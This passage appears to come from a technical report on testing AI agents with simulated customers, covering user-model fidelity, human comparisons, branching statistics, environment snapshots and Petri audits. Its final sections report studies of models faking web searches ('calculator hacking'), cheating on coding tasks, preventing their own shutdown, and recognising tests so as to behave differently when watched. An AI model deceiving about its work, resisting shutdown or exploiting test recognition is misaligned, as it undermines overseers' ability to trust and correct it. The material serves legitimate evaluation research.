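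| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.014 | 59.9% | 64.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $0.006 | 75.2% | 72.0% |

The most expensive model wasn't the most faithful. Jain and Sandhu suggest setting a minimum faithfulness score and choosing the cheapest model that reaches it. For a minimum of 84%, that is Gemma 4 31B. Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 1.9 points higher but costs 3.2 times as much. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6-35B and GPT-5.4 mini are never the best choice under this rule, because each had a cheaper and more faithful alternative. However, prices change, and the models ran with different reasoning settings.

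The agent's success rate is a poor guide to the simulated user's fidelity. In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the simulated user broke at least one of its instructions. At the phone company, the agent succeeded in 94.7% of tasks whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1 mini played the customer, but the two models' fidelity scores were 47.4% and 73.7%, respectively.

The most common failure, with 480 cases, was giving information too early. One simulated customer began by giving a name and phone number that the agent was supposed to request. Such conversations succeeded about as often as others, but in the successful ones the agent made on average 1.06 fewer tool calls. If the grinder's owner volunteers that the noise began on the first day, a branch can end with the right return, but the tester can't tell from it whether the agent would have asked.

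The simulated customer departed from its goal less often, in 134 cases, for example by ending the conversation too soon or accepting a forbidden outcome. The agent's success rate was about 52 percentage points lower in those cases. The departures may not have caused all of those failures, since a simulated customer may also give up because the agent is already failing.

The grading has weaknesses too. The same model wrote and applied the criteria, and one of the two researchers checked only a small sample. In 54 phone-company conversations, the simulated customer failed to carry out a required action on the phone, but 23 of them still met every criterion. A high score shows that a model mostly follows its instructions, not that it behaves like a real customer.

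### User errors that decide a result

Estimates of how often the simulated user determines a task's outcome vary with the task and with what counts as an error. Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed runs on the shop tasks and attributed four to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instruction and the other 36 to the agent.

Barres and colleagues sampled conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the user, and had two people check each one. The simulated user made at least one error in 47% of the airline conversations, 40% of the shop conversations and 16% of the phone company conversations. It made errors that rendered the task impossible in 13%, 12% and 6% respectively, though the 6% is only three conversations. They attribute the phone company's lower rates to the tools its simulated customers use, which limit what they can do and report.

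*AppWorld-UL* (2026) adds simulated users to the AppWorld apps described earlier and reports that 4 of 312 replies were wrong. This rate is per reply, so the share of affected runs could be higher.

Even a modest error rate in the simulated user can greatly lower pass^k. If the simulated user makes a task impossible in 12% of runs, independently each time, a perfect agent has a pass^1 of 88% and a pass^4 of only about 60%. A tester who sees only the scores would conclude that the agent is unreliable.

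Errors by the simulated user can also raise the score. *SEATauBench* (2026), a version of these tests in Southeast Asian languages, therefore separates serious errors that helped the agent, such as supplying information the customer should have withheld, from those that hindered it. The two kinds may partly cancel out in the average success rate, but either can reverse the result for a single pair of branches.

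Testers can check for such errors before they count a run. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, checks, for example, whether the simulated user left out needed information or hung up while giving it. It also looks for users that get stuck repeating a request the agent has already fulfilled. The agent then makes the change twice, so the final database doesn't match the expected one.

Discarding every run affected by a simulated user's error can bias a comparison of branches, as with cache misses in recorded traffic. This could happen, for example, if "defective" leads to more questions and therefore more user errors. It is safer to repeat the affected branches with a new user reply and report how many runs each option lost.

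### How much the choice of user model matters

In UserProxyBench, GPT-5.5's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% when only the model simulating the customer changed. With one run per task, the standard error of the difference between two user models is about three percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a 15-point gap. In the shop tasks, the rate ranged from 58.8% with GPT-5.4 mini as the customer to 88.6% with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

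*Lost in Simulation* (2026) found a smaller effect for a GPT-4o agent on τ-bench's shop tasks. With three of the user models, the agent's success rate was between about 67% and 71%, but replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated user changed the rate by nearly nine points.

In AppWorld-UL, by contrast, results varied little across user models. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, the two success measures had standard deviations of 2.2 and 1.4 points. A likely reason is that the simulated user mainly clears up gaps in a task, which leaves less room for different behaviour than a whole customer-service conversation. Each of these three comparisons used a single agent, so they don't show whether changing the user model would also change how agents rank.

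When a tester compares two branches with the same user model, a general shift in success rates affects both and largely cancels out, unless the simulated user's behaviour favours one of the options. For example, a customer who volunteers every detail makes it easier for the agent to justify "defective" but hardly affects "changed my mind". The tester can check for this by repeating some branches of each kind with a second user model from step 12 onward.

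## How simulated users compare with people

Jain and Sandhu measured whether simulated customers follow their instructions, but not whether people given the same instructions would behave the same way. To find out, other researchers had people play the customer in τ-bench tasks and chat with the same agent that the simulated customers chatted with. If simulated customers are a good substitute for people, the agent should succeed about as often with both and fail for similar reasons.

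### Participants in four countries

*Lost in Simulation* recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. To choose tasks for them, the study ran each of τ-bench's shop tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. It sorted the tasks into six levels by number of successes, from none to five, and took three from each level. Each participant did four of these 18 tasks with the same GPT-4o agent, and τ-bench's usual program scored the result. The study removed names and personality descriptions from the instructions so that they wouldn't influence how participants wrote.

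The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. Both were split into three age groups. Participants in the other countries were aged 18 to 34. Each group had about 40 people, except the oldest group of AAVE speakers, which had 22.

The study measures the mismatch between people and simulated customers with a calibration error:

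E = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at difficulty level i, sᵢ is its success rate with the simulated customer, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. For the American participants, E was 15.1 percentage points. The overall success rates differed much less, at 45.2% with people and 50% with the simulated customer, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The agent succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with people on tasks it had never solved with the simulated customer, but in only 39.0% on tasks it had solved with the simulated customer three times out of five.

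Some of the first gap would probably have appeared even if the simulated customer behaved exactly like a person. An agent that solves a task 15% of the time still has a 44% chance of failing it five times in a row. Some tasks therefore landed in the lowest level through bad luck, and new runs would have raised their success rate above zero. Bad luck doesn't easily explain the second gap, because new runs would more likely have raised those tasks' success rates towards the 68% average for all shop tasks. But with only three tasks per level, one unusual task could account for much of the second gap.

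### Dialect, age and country

The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The simulated customer also matched AAVE speakers less closely, with a calibration error of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 for Standard American English speakers. The difference in success remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap grew from 8 points in the youngest group to 19 in the oldest, though the 19-point figure depends on just 22 older AAVE speakers. The study can't separate the effects of dialect and race, because it recruited only Black AAVE speakers and only White speakers of Standard American English.

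For participants aged 18 to 34, the results were:

| Group | Calibration error (points) | Agent's success rate with people |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, AAVE | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The differences in success between countries could be due to chance. But the row for India shows that a similar average doesn't guarantee a good match. The agent did almost as well with Indian participants as with young speakers of Standard American English, yet the simulated customer predicted the Indian participants' results at each difficulty level as poorly as it predicted those of young AAVE speakers.

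The researchers tried to improve the match by changing the simulated customer's prompt. Telling it to use fewer polite phrases reduced the calibration error by 4 to 6 points for AAVE speakers, Indians and Kenyans, but increased it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving it a local name and city reduced the error by 7.9 points for India but increased it by 8.6 points for Kenya. Some of this may be noise. After the politeness change, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level, which affects how the error is calculated.

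### Different mistakes

The simulated customers wrote about as many messages as people did, and their messages were about as long. But they asked questions in 18.8% of their messages, compared with 9.8% for people, and used words like "please" and "thank you" in 39.2%, compared with 19.9% for people.

The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and decided who had caused each failure. With simulated customers, they blamed the agent alone in 48.9% of cases and the customer alone in 40.0%. With people, they blamed the agent in 24.5% and the customer in 62.2%. People misunderstood instructions or carried out only part of them.

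The agent's mistakes also differed between simulated users and people. It left out or misstated a required fact in 31.4% of the simulated conversations, compared with 12% to 24% of those with people, depending on the group. It took unnecessary actions more often with people. A developer who reads only simulated failures might therefore work on how the agent reports refunds and overlook what it does when a customer forgets half of the request.

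### 31 simulators and 451 people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer across all 165 shop and airline tasks in the original τ-bench. GPT-5.2 was the agent in every conversation. Three separate groups of people each completed the full set of tasks, so the researchers could also measure how much people differ from one another.

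They compared behaviour in four areas: style, the amount of information given, questions and expressions of doubt, and reactions to errors. Each area contains several measures, such as the share of messages with three words or fewer. If a measure has the value m for the model and h for people, its score is

100 × 2 min(m, h) / (m + h)

so equal values score 100. For example, 29.0% of people's messages were very short, but only 1.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of about 7. Polite messages made up 15.3% for people and 49.0% for GPT-4o, which gives about 48.

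The overall index averages the scores for the four areas with two others, which measure how closely the agent's success rates and the customers' ratings match. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared the three groups with each other, while the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Models that rank higher as assistants were not reliably better at playing customers, except within OpenAI's GPT series.

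The models were more uniform and cooperative than people and tended to give more information at the start. In a task about returning an air purifier, one participant answered the agent's request for identification with just a name and postcode, and needed eight messages. GPT-4o wrote full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three. When the agent opened the wrong flight reservation in another task, the participant wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologised and asked for help. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the averages. Their measure of reactions to errors counts certain words and phrases in all messages, so it doesn't show how a model responds to any particular mistake.

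An easier customer should raise the agent's success rate, and most of the general-purpose models did raise it when they played the customer. GPT-5.2, as the agent, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with a simulated customer. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the most human-like customer overall, but the agent's success rates with it differed from those with people by an average of 11.9 points across difficulty levels. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose overall index was only 60.3, the average difference was 8.1 points, no more than between groups of people.

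The human conversations may also be tidier than real ones. The researchers used GPT-5 to check whether each participant had followed the instructions and answered the survey thoughtfully, and kept only the conversations that passed. In a test on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 15, including 6 that a researcher considered acceptable. A filter like this can remove confused or terse people as well as careless ones, so the true gap between people and simulated customers could be larger than the study found.

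A longer prompt didn't close the gap between simulated users and people. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and push back. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed doubt in 13% of its messages, while people did so in 6% of theirs. Its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its results matched the human ones less well.

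### Ratings after the conversation

Testers also use simulated customers to rate the agent. Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave people and models the same survey, and examined GPT-5.1's ratings in detail. Compared with people, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's resemblance to a human higher by 55% of the scale and its overall performance higher by 18%. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again. It gave lower ratings than people only on whether the task had succeeded, and the difference was slight.

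People often disagreed with τ-bench's scoring program. They considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations the program scored as failures, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those it scored as successes. Some disagreement is expected, because a customer may be happy with a refund that the shop's policy forbids. "Success" in these comparisons therefore means that the program scored the conversation as a success, and customers may disagree.

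### One benchmark and many role-players

*Lost in Simulation* and the Sim2Real study both find that simulated customers are too polite and too easy to deal with, but their findings aren't fully independent because both use the original τ-bench, whose tasks and scoring have known faults. Comparing people and models on the same tasks reduces the effect of these faults but doesn't remove it, because people and models may interpret an ambiguous instruction differently.

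Both studies also compare simulated customers with people playing customers. A participant who has never owned the grinder learns from the instructions that it was loud from the first day, and may forget, while a real owner knows this and has money at stake. Some of the 62.2% of failures that *Lost in Simulation* attributes to people may therefore be due to the role-playing. Real customers may also be angrier than paid participants, or leave when the agent annoys them, whereas participants tend to stay.

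### Simulated shoppers at Amazon

In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) used Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, instead of τ-bench. Forty Americans each completed two shopping tasks with it, such as finding a monitor for up to $400. The researchers then gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a description of each participant, based on a survey of their background, personality and shopping habits, and had it repeat that person's tasks as a "digital twin".

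People and their twins wrote about the same number of messages, 1.9 and 2.1 per task. They also mostly agreed on whether to buy something, but this is weak evidence of a match because every participant bought something, so a twin that always bought would have agreed with all of them. Their sequences of actions differed considerably, with a similarity of only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The twins opened more recommended products and followed up on more of the questions that Rufus suggested.

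A twin chose the same product as its human counterpart in just 1.3% of cases. Amazon sells many suitable monitors, and the same person might choose another one the next day, so this figure doesn't show that the twin misjudged the person. To interpret the figure, the researchers would have needed some participants to repeat the task.

The twins' comments were more one-sided than people's: they praised how efficient and well organised Rufus was and rarely complained. People liked its speed too, but some complained that it showed them clothes for the wrong gender or gave them fewer options than an ordinary search. However, the twins were less satisfied than people with the products they had chosen.

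### Models trained to play users

AI companies train models like GPT-4o to be helpful, which is poor preparation for playing a vague or stubborn customer. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model, UserLM-8B, to play the user. They took 343,951 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o summarise what each person wanted. From this summary and the conversation so far, UserLM-8B learned to predict the person's next message and when the person would stop writing.

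They tested how well it keeps to its role by having an assistant claim not to know the answer to the user's multiple-choice question and ask the user for it. They tested how well it keeps to its goal by having the assistant suggest a different topic. Their other tests compared its wording and the end of the conversation with those of real people:

| | GPT-4o as user | UserLM-8B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
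| Variety of words in opening messages | 74.4% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| Average rating as human-written by an AI-text detector | 3.3% | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Accuracy in ending the conversation (F1, out of 100) | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| Kept to the user's role | 38.9% | 94.0% | – |
| Kept to the original goal | 71.0% | 94.7% | – |

On 65 mathematics and programming tasks, GPT-4o as the assistant also scored lower when UserLM-8B played the user (57.4%) than when another copy of GPT-4o did (74.6%). Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic, but no people took part in the experiment, so that score could be too low. UserLM-8B added demands that weren't in the task, such as that a program must not use certain built-in functions, far more often than GPT-4o did (43.8% against 1.1%). In τ-bench, an added demand can change the correct outcome, and the agent may then fail for doing what the customer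 asked.

UserLM-8B did worse in the Sim2Real study, with an overall index of 62.0, compared with 71.2 for GPT-4o. It put nearly twice as many order numbers, email addresses and similar details into each message as people did, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Its reactions to errors were closer to people's than GPT-4o's were, but GPT-4o matched people better in the other three areas of behaviour.

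The simulated user needs different skills in the two studies. Naous and colleagues trained UserLM-8B on short summaries of a goal, because a model given every detail tended to repeat them. A τ-bench instruction does give the details, with conditions and fallback wishes, and the customer has to keep track of them over a long conversation. The agent did worse with UserLM-8B and three other specialised models than with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models struggling to follow complex instructions, not to greater realism.

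*HumanLM* (2026) describes a model that writes down what the user probably believes and feels before it writes the reply. In a study with 111 participants, its replies were the most similar to what people wrote. But a version of it, HumanLM-opinion, came last of the 31 models in the Sim2Real study, with an overall index of 46.9. Training on real conversations has therefore made models sound more like people in open conversation, but has not yet made them better at playing customers in tasks with exact requirements. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), even developers who train assistants with simulated users mostly use general models that role-play.

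### Failures that a simulated user hides or invents

Suppose the shop's agent asks whether the customer wants a refund or an exchange, and the customer writes "yes please". The agent guesses and files the wrong one. To find this failure by branching, the tester needs a simulated customer who sometimes gives short, unclear answers like this.

If GPT-4o's average rate of very short messages applies at this point, the chance of getting at least one in fifty branches is about 40% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). At the human rate, the tester would expect 14 or 15, although not all of them would be ambiguous. Running more branches helps if the simulated customer rarely writes such replies, but not if it never does. Three hundred branches without a failure suggest that the failure rate is below about 1% with this simulated customer, but they don't put any limit on the rate with people.

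When a simulated customer behaves erratically and the agent then does something harmful, the tester has to decide whether the failure matters. UserLM-8B, playing the customer, might suddenly demand a gift card or reply as if it worked for the shop. An agent should probably cope with a confused customer, but a failure that occurs only when the customer claims to work for the shop is weak evidence of how the agent handles ordinary returns. It may still be relevant to a security test.

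A tester can deal with both problems by separating how often people give a certain reply from what the agent does after it. The tester collects replies from human conversations, inserts one of them at step 13, and runs several branches from there. The share of conversations that fail in this way is then roughly

P(failure) = P(people give this reply) × P(agent fails after it)

For example, if 5% of people answer "yes please" and the agent fails in 6 of 50 branches (12%) after this reply, about 0.6% of conversations fail in this way. The 5% comes from data on people and the 12% from the branches. The estimate assumes that the simulated customer behaves realistically after the inserted reply. It will be too low if the simulated customer immediately corrects the agent's wrong guess but most people wouldn't notice it.

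A simulated customer can also hide a failure by accepting bad work. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the usual quality checks would reveal this. The researchers instructed simulated users to approve work despite errors or missing requirements, then scored the conversations with three existing sets of measures. These users got higher combined scores than unmodified ones. The researchers' own measures of group behaviour detected the problem when every user approved broken work, but not when half did. Testers looking for failures should therefore check individual approvals against the shop's database, even if the simulated customers resemble people on average.

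### Whether agent rankings hold

Simulated users are cheap, available at any time and, unlike people, able to resume a conversation from any point. The main defence of them is that they can rank agents correctly without predicting exact success rates. If a simulated customer raises every agent's success rate by ten points, for example, the ranking stays the same. Zhou, Sun and colleagues similarly defend simulated users as useful for repeatable experiments and broad comparisons, provided that people check any claim about real users.

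This defence fails if an easy customer helps some agents more than others. Suppose agent A never asks for missing information. It succeeds 80% of the time when the customer gives every detail at the start, and 50% of the time otherwise. Agent B always asks, and its success rates in the same two cases are 75% and 70%. If 90% of simulated customers give every detail at the start, A leads by 77% to 74.5% in the simulation. If only 40% of real customers do, B leads by 72% to 62% with them.

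The two large τ-bench studies can't show how often this happens, because people talked to only one agent in each. Zhou, Sun and colleagues repeated part of their study with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and the order of the five simulated customers they compared hardly changed. This suggests that their index, which ranks simulated customers rather than agents, doesn't depend much on the agent.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues test whether simulated users produce the same ranking of agents as real users, outside τ-bench. They use 351 real sessions in which people worked with agents on things like web apps and games. Simulated users repeat these sessions with various agents, and a language model labels each simulated user's reactions, for example as acceptance, correction or rejection. The researchers rank the agents by these reactions and compare the order with a ranking based on real users' reactions.

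None of the six simulators tested was best at everything. One from an earlier benchmark, SimulatorArena, came closest to the real ranking, while the researchers' own simulator, which works from a detailed profile of each user, behaved most like real users. Testers may therefore need one simulator to rank agents and another to study conversations. In the ranking test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled both the real and the simulated reactions, so if it misreads certain reactions in both, the rankings may agree more than they should.

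The test isn't very sensitive either. When the researchers told simulated users to favour one agent, agreement with the real ranking fell by only 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. The three existing sets of measures didn't reliably detect the favouritism. Simulated users could therefore get a high ranking score and still favour one agent.

The most direct check for a tester comparing two agents in a τ-bench-style shop is to have people talk to both. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend doing this on a smaller set of tasks, with easy and hard ones from each domain, and reporting whether the ranking stays the same. Even a smaller set can require many conversations. At success rates around 60%, it takes about 190 independent conversations per agent to reduce the standard error of the difference to five percentage points. That is enough to confirm a lead of ten points or more, but confirming a lead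 of two or three points would take thousands.

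## Branching when site, clock and user are all simulated

In a fully simulated product return, the shop is a replica with its own database, the courier is a fake service that keeps state between requests, every program reads the same simulated clock, and a language model plays the customer. At step 12, the tester can save the state of everything the agent deals with, not just the agent's machine. If commercial language models play the agent or the customer, they are the only parts the tester doesn't control.

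### Saving and restoring step 12

The tester waits until the agent has received the result of step 12, then stops the simulated clock at 23:40 and pauses the shop's and courier's programs, as when copying the shop alone. Otherwise the saved set might contain the same email in both the shop's queue and the agent's inbox, and the restored shop would send it again.

Once everything has stopped, the tester can copy the parts in any order and store them under one label. The table shows what can happen in the "defective" branch if the tester restores all but one part.

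| Part not restored | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Agent's machine | The browser shows a confirmation for "changed my mind", but the shop has no return |
| Agent's context | The model has already read about the fee and may choose "defective" to avoid it |
| Shop's database | The order already has a return, so the shop refuses the form |
| Clock and scheduled events | It is past midnight, so the shop refuses any return |
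| Random-number generators | The courier offers a different collection day, for reasons unrelated to the form |
| Customer's hidden goal and conversation | The customer now wants an exchange, although they asked for a refund earlier |

To start a branch, the tester loads all the parts while the clock is still stopped, checks that every program reports 23:40, and starts the clock last. If the clock started earlier, a scheduled job could run on a half-restored database. Each branch works on its own copy of the saved set, and the saved set itself never changes. Wang and Zheng enforce the same rule for files by making the original read-only while branches exist.

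Testers usually have to assemble such a set themselves. According to *Safe to Resume?* (2026), existing agent checkpoints mainly preserve what the agent needs to continue, and don't systematically track how that state depends on the outside world, random choices and lasting effects.

### The control test

Before changing the agent's action, the tester should check that the restored copy behaves like the original. They restore the set, leave the agent's model switched off, and feed in the recorded actions from step 13 onward, beginning with "changed my mind", along with the customer's recorded messages. A program compares every observation with the one from the first run. If they match, the tester can be much more confident that later differences between branches come from the changed action.

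A mismatch often indicates its cause. A page with the next day's date suggests that some program still reads the real clock, and an error about an existing return suggests that the database includes changes made after the save. The test is best run at least a day after the save, because a program that reads the real clock may still pass if the test runs only a minute later.

If the simulated customer's replies vary, they need a separate check. The tester can have the user model answer the same message twenty times and check that facts, such as the box being open, stay the same.

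The control test covers only the recorded path, so it can't reveal an error in the shop's rules for "defective". A new action can also change which random numbers the programs receive. If the "defective" form makes the shop draw an extra random number for a photo's ID, the courier may get the next number in the sequence and offer a different collection day. Giving each program its own random-number generator prevents this.

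OpenAI used a similar control on a large scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply, to predict how often it would misbehave after release. As a control, they had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment and compared the results with its real behaviour there, which isolated errors caused by the test environment.

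These errors accounted for most of the inaccuracy in the worst predictions. One such prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2. With a perfect test environment, the largest error for any type of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Without the control, the researchers might have blamed the inaccuracy on the change in users' conversations between releases.

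For each branch, the tester should log the label of the saved set, the result of the control test, and all actions and observations with both simulated and real times. The log should also include the versions, prompts and settings of the agent and user models, the random seeds, the shop's database before and after the branch, and every cache miss or unsupported request.

### How many continuations a random user requires

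If the customer's replies vary, one continuation per option says little. Suppose the return succeeds in 60% of continuations with "defective" and 50% with "changed my mind". The number of continuations needed for each option is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. If p₁ is 0.6 and p₂ is 0.5, n is about 385 continuations for each option, or about 770 in total. Telling 55% from 50% would take about 1,560 for each option.

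Pairing can reduce this number. The tester gives the customer the same random draws in one "defective" and one "changed my mind" continuation, then uses new draws for the next pair. An impatient customer then affects both options, and much of that effect cancels out when the tester compares them. If r is the correlation between the two outcomes in a pair, the number of pairs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))] / (p₁ − p₂)²

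With r = 0.5, this gives about 193 pairs, which is half as many continuations as independent outcomes would require. At this correlation, both continuations succeed or both fail in about three-quarters of the pairs, compared with half if the outcomes were independent. The tester also has to analyse the results as pairs, for example with McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs with different outcomes.

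The correlation weakens as the conversations diverge. The user model's next-token probabilities depend on the conversation so far, so the same draw may select "yes" after a question about a refund and "why" after one about a defect. From then on, the replies differ in wording and length, so the same draws no longer have comparable effects. Variation in the agent's model lowers the correlation further. If r falls to 0.2, the tester needs about 308 pairs.

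A tester can preserve some of the correlation by drawing the customer's traits at the start, such as their patience and how closely they read a page. Both instructions include these traits, which stay the same whatever the agent asks. If a trait helps one option and hurts the other, pairing can raise the required number above 385, because the correlation r is then negative.

Even 385 continuations per option from step 12 give evidence about only this return. The tester has to branch from many different runs to draw a conclusion about returns in general.

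### Forks and merges with permanent effects

Restoring the simulated shop's database removes the first return completely. If a service such as the courier stays real, its records remain and can conflict with a new branch. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) identifies when an agent can branch safely despite such records.

In one example, an agent is buying one laptop for a school. It saves a checkpoint, gets approval for one purchase and authorises payment to supplier R. It then restores the checkpoint to compare supplier L. The restored workspace has no record of the approval or the payment, so the agent may request approval again or pay both suppliers.

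Their checker therefore uses a record that the agent can't change. It contains the task's structure and required results, the calls that refer to the same action, all earlier authorisations, each call's progress, and the rules for calls still in progress when a branch begins. Before a fork, restore or merge, the checker lists every order of calls that would complete the task within the rules. It then removes any order that could make a required result impossible partway through. If no orders remain, it rejects the operation and supplies a proof that another program can check. Otherwise, the agent may follow any that remain.

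Two plans that are safe separately may not be safe together. Suppose a normal software release requires approval before deployment, while an emergency release requires deployment first and a report afterwards. If the agent must keep both possible, the checker rejects the combination, because deploying first rules out the normal release and forbidding deployment before approval rules out the emergency one.

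After a restore, a repeated request for the same approval reuses the original authorisation. ACRFence's replay-or-fork rule serves a similar purpose, but it relies on a language model to judge whether two calls mean the same thing. Zheng, Song and colleagues register each call's identity in advance, and they verified their core results with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Their method requires every call to pass through trusted software and fit a finite list of registered calls. This is feasible for a courier's API but much harder for an agent that clicks freely through a shop's website.

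### Returning to a past moment

A snapshot works only if the tester took it at the right time. In *What Could the Agent See at 19:05?*, Sahu and Arora (2026) instead reconstruct past moments from a finished record. Their system at Microsoft uses real material, such as support tickets, to generate a fictional workplace episode with dated emails, chats and code changes.

In one episode, a payments service fails at 18:42 and the team resolves the incident at 20:55. At 19:05, an engineer asks the agent for the incident's status. The correct answer is "acknowledged", with three timeline entries, but the final record has the status "resolved" and ten entries.

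The incident's own record existed before 19:05 and changed later, so deleting records created after 19:05 isn't enough. Fixed rules first delete the record's later entries and blank out values such as the time of resolution. A language model then infers what the rules can't determine, such as the old status, and rewrites text that mentions later events. The system does this in advance for every moment when something happened. During a test it only looks up the stored differences, so every run gets identical data. It also hides anything the person asking wasn't allowed to see.

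Sahu and Arora don't measure how accurate the reconstructions are, and they consider checking this an open problem. The system reconstructs what the agent could have read, but not what would have followed from a different action. They leave forking an episode at a decision to future work. In the product return, this method could recover the order as it stood at 23:40 without a snapshot, but only a working shop could process "defective".

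### Petri's text-only environment

Petri uses a single language model, the auditor, to play both the user and the tools. Anthropic released it as open-source software in October 2025 to test models for problems such as deception and flattery. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make the tests more realistic. With the current version, Petri 3.0, Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that makes evaluation software.

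Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes a test called an audit, in which an auditor model receives a short instruction. For the product return, the instruction might be to play a customer and see whether the agent will invent a defect to avoid a fee. The auditor writes the agent's system prompt, defines its tools and sends the first message. When the agent calls a tool, the auditor makes up the result, and no real code runs. A third model then judges the transcript. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 ready-made instructions and 38 scales for the judge, and gives a default limit of 30 turns.

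Branching takes little work here because the whole environment is text, with no database or browser to copy. To go back to step 12, Petri returns the agent's conversation to that point, and the auditor writes a different message or tool result. The auditor can do this on its own during an audit, for example to try a gentler request after a refusal.

However, the auditor still has the abandoned branch in its context. This helps it search for failures but makes the branches unsuitable for a controlled comparison. After seeing the agent refuse to write "defective", the auditor may play a more persuasive customer, and the branches would then differ in more than one action. For a fair comparison, the tester would have to restore the auditor's context too. The tool results can also contradict each other because a language model generates them.

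### The realism of Petri's audits

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how easily a model can tell Petri's audits from real conversations. A judge model sees one of each and picks the one it thinks is real. The realism win rate is how often it picks the audit, so 50% would mean it can't tell them apart. In programming tasks that tempted the agent to cheat, the rate was 4.6%. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised it to 32.8%.

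These materials helped much less in a scenario where the agent could prevent its own shutdown. The rate was near zero even with them. Rewriting the scenario raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the rewritten version raised it to 19.3%. An unusual situation can look like a test even when its details are realistic.

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had a copy of the tested model criticise each of the auditor's planned actions and choose the most realistic version. The win rate rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. Each model judged its own audits, so the differences between models partly reflect how good each is at spotting a test.

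They also tested Dish, an add-on that runs the agent inside its real software, such as Claude Code. According to Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri*, the tool definitions are real, but the auditor still makes up most of the tool results. Dish raised the rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 in programming scenarios and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The gains for the other three models weren't statistically significant.

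Ahlqvist and colleagues also used the extra computing power for branches, allowing the auditor 235 turns instead of 30. This produced a median of five to nine branches per audit, depending on the model. The worst behaviour in any branch was more concerning than in the refined audits, but the branches were less realistic. With Sonnet 4.6, even the most realistic branches had a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for the refined audits. The selected branches were also three to five times as long as ordinary audits, which may have given the judge more clues.

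### Whether models recognise tests

Low win rates matter if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. A model might act honestly because it expects someone to check, or recklessly because it expects no real consequences. In the product return example, it might refuse to invent a defect in the simulated shop but invent one for a real customer.

Models can often recognise tests when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeats a 2025 measurement by Needham and colleagues with newer models and tests. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a model gives a random test a higher suspicion score than a random real conversation, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5, the best model in the 2025 study scored 0.83, and the twelve models in the new study scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The two studies used different conversations, so their scores aren't directly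 comparable.

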